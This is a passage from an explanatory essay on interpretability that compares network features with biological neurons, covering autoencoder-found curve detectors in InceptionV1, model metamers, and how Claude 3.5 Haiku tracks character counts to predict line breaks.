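In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton applied the autoencoders to the network's early layers. The ten curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues had studied left gaps at some orientations. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors, which filled such gaps but had not been apparent in individual units. They also split some mixed units into parts with simpler preferences. Someone testing the network one unit at a time could have concluded that it lacked detectors for certain curves.

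This result changes what researchers should compare between a network and an animal, because a neuron might correspond to a combination of units, or a unit to a combination of neurons. But allowing any combination makes a match easier to find and therefore weaker evidence. A feature recovered by the autoencoder needs the same tests as a unit, because the autoencoder selects patterns that describe the layer's activity compactly, whether or not later layers use them.

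### Stimuli that a network cannot tell apart

Even a correctly identified preference does not show which differences between stimuli a unit ignores. A unit with weights of −½, 1 and −½ on three neighbouring pixels responds with 1 to a thin line of brightness 0, 1, 0. It gives the same response to 4, 3, 0, which looks more like an edge.

In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested for such blind spots in whole layers of vision and hearing networks. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity in one layer as a natural image or sound. They called the results model metamers, after the term for physically different lights that look the same to people. The networks put metamers in the same categories as the originals. People often couldn't recognise metamers that matched the later layers, and other networks also failed to recognise many of them.

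The networks could therefore agree with people about natural images and sounds, yet ignore quite different changes to them than people do. This is a serious problem for explanations that depend on what a system ignores, such as an account of how it recognises an object from any angle. It matters less for a claim about one early filter, because researchers can work out directly from its weights which changes have no effect.

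Ding and colleagues' varied images are a version of the same test for a single neuron, since they look different but all excite it strongly. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had also presented varied images that excite one network unit, all of which contain a change from fine to coarse detail. Running both searches with the same settings would show whether the mouse neurons and the network's units tolerate the same changes as well as preferring similar images.

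### Counting characters in a language model

The most thoroughly tested comparison of this kind in a larger model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025), which examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only a list of numbers standing for words and parts of words, but predicting a break requires the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word.

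Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's activity. Ten features in the early layers respond to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular point along a track. The ranges widen as the count rises, as often happens when animals perceive numbers. Other features respond when a certain number of characters remain before the end of the line. The researchers compare these to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

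As the character count rises, the model's activity follows a curve through about six dimensions. A weighted sum of that activity explains 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, which could have wrongly suggested that the model stores the count as a single quantity that grows with each character.

The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified, two-dimensional version, a count i corresponds to an angle θi on a circle and a line width k to an angle θk. If the model turns the second angle back by θs, the match between the two is

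cos(θ(k − i − s))

which is largest when s characters remain. Attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different places in a text, carry out this kind of rotation. Several heads use different values of s. With only one of them, the model could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

This formula also describes how Jeffress's coincidence detectors respond to a tone, except that their version uses microseconds instead of characters. The language model compares quantities in the same way as the detectors, but no part of it delays a signal until another arrives.

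A single circle would be a poor way to store 150 different counts, because neighbouring counts would be only 2.4° apart and have a similarity (the cosine of that angle) of 0.999. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply and separate neighbouring counts, but they also make some distant counts more alike again. If a second circle turns five times as fast and both circles have equal weight, the similarity falls to −0.10 for counts 15 apart and rises to 0.65 for counts 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds in the model, and showed in a simulation that they arise whenever many points have to spread out in a few dimensions. Because this explanation is based on efficiency, it could apply to neurons too.

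Gurnee and colleagues then changed the model's activity. When they removed the dimensions that carry the character count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next item was a line break. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions. In another test, the last line contained 42 characters out of a limit of about 50, so the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the activity for 42 with the average activity for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break, and altering six dimensions was enough to do this. They obtained similar results for the features that track the remaining space.

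The researchers also used the mechanism to design an illusion. Some attention heads normally attend to the previous line break, which marks where the character count starts. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can also mark a starting point, and the same heads attend to it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text without changing the length of the line, the model failed to predict the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, but those that drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

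These experiments support the account of how the model counts characters. The comparison with place cells has less support because it depends on the features' overlapping, widening ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call the analogies imperfect. The comparison with boundary cells holds a little further, since the heads detect the approaching end of a line at any line width, much as a boundary cell responds to a wall wherever the wall is. But the model finds the distance to the end of the line by comparing two character counts, and nothing in a boundary cell's tuning indicates that an animal makes a similar comparison.
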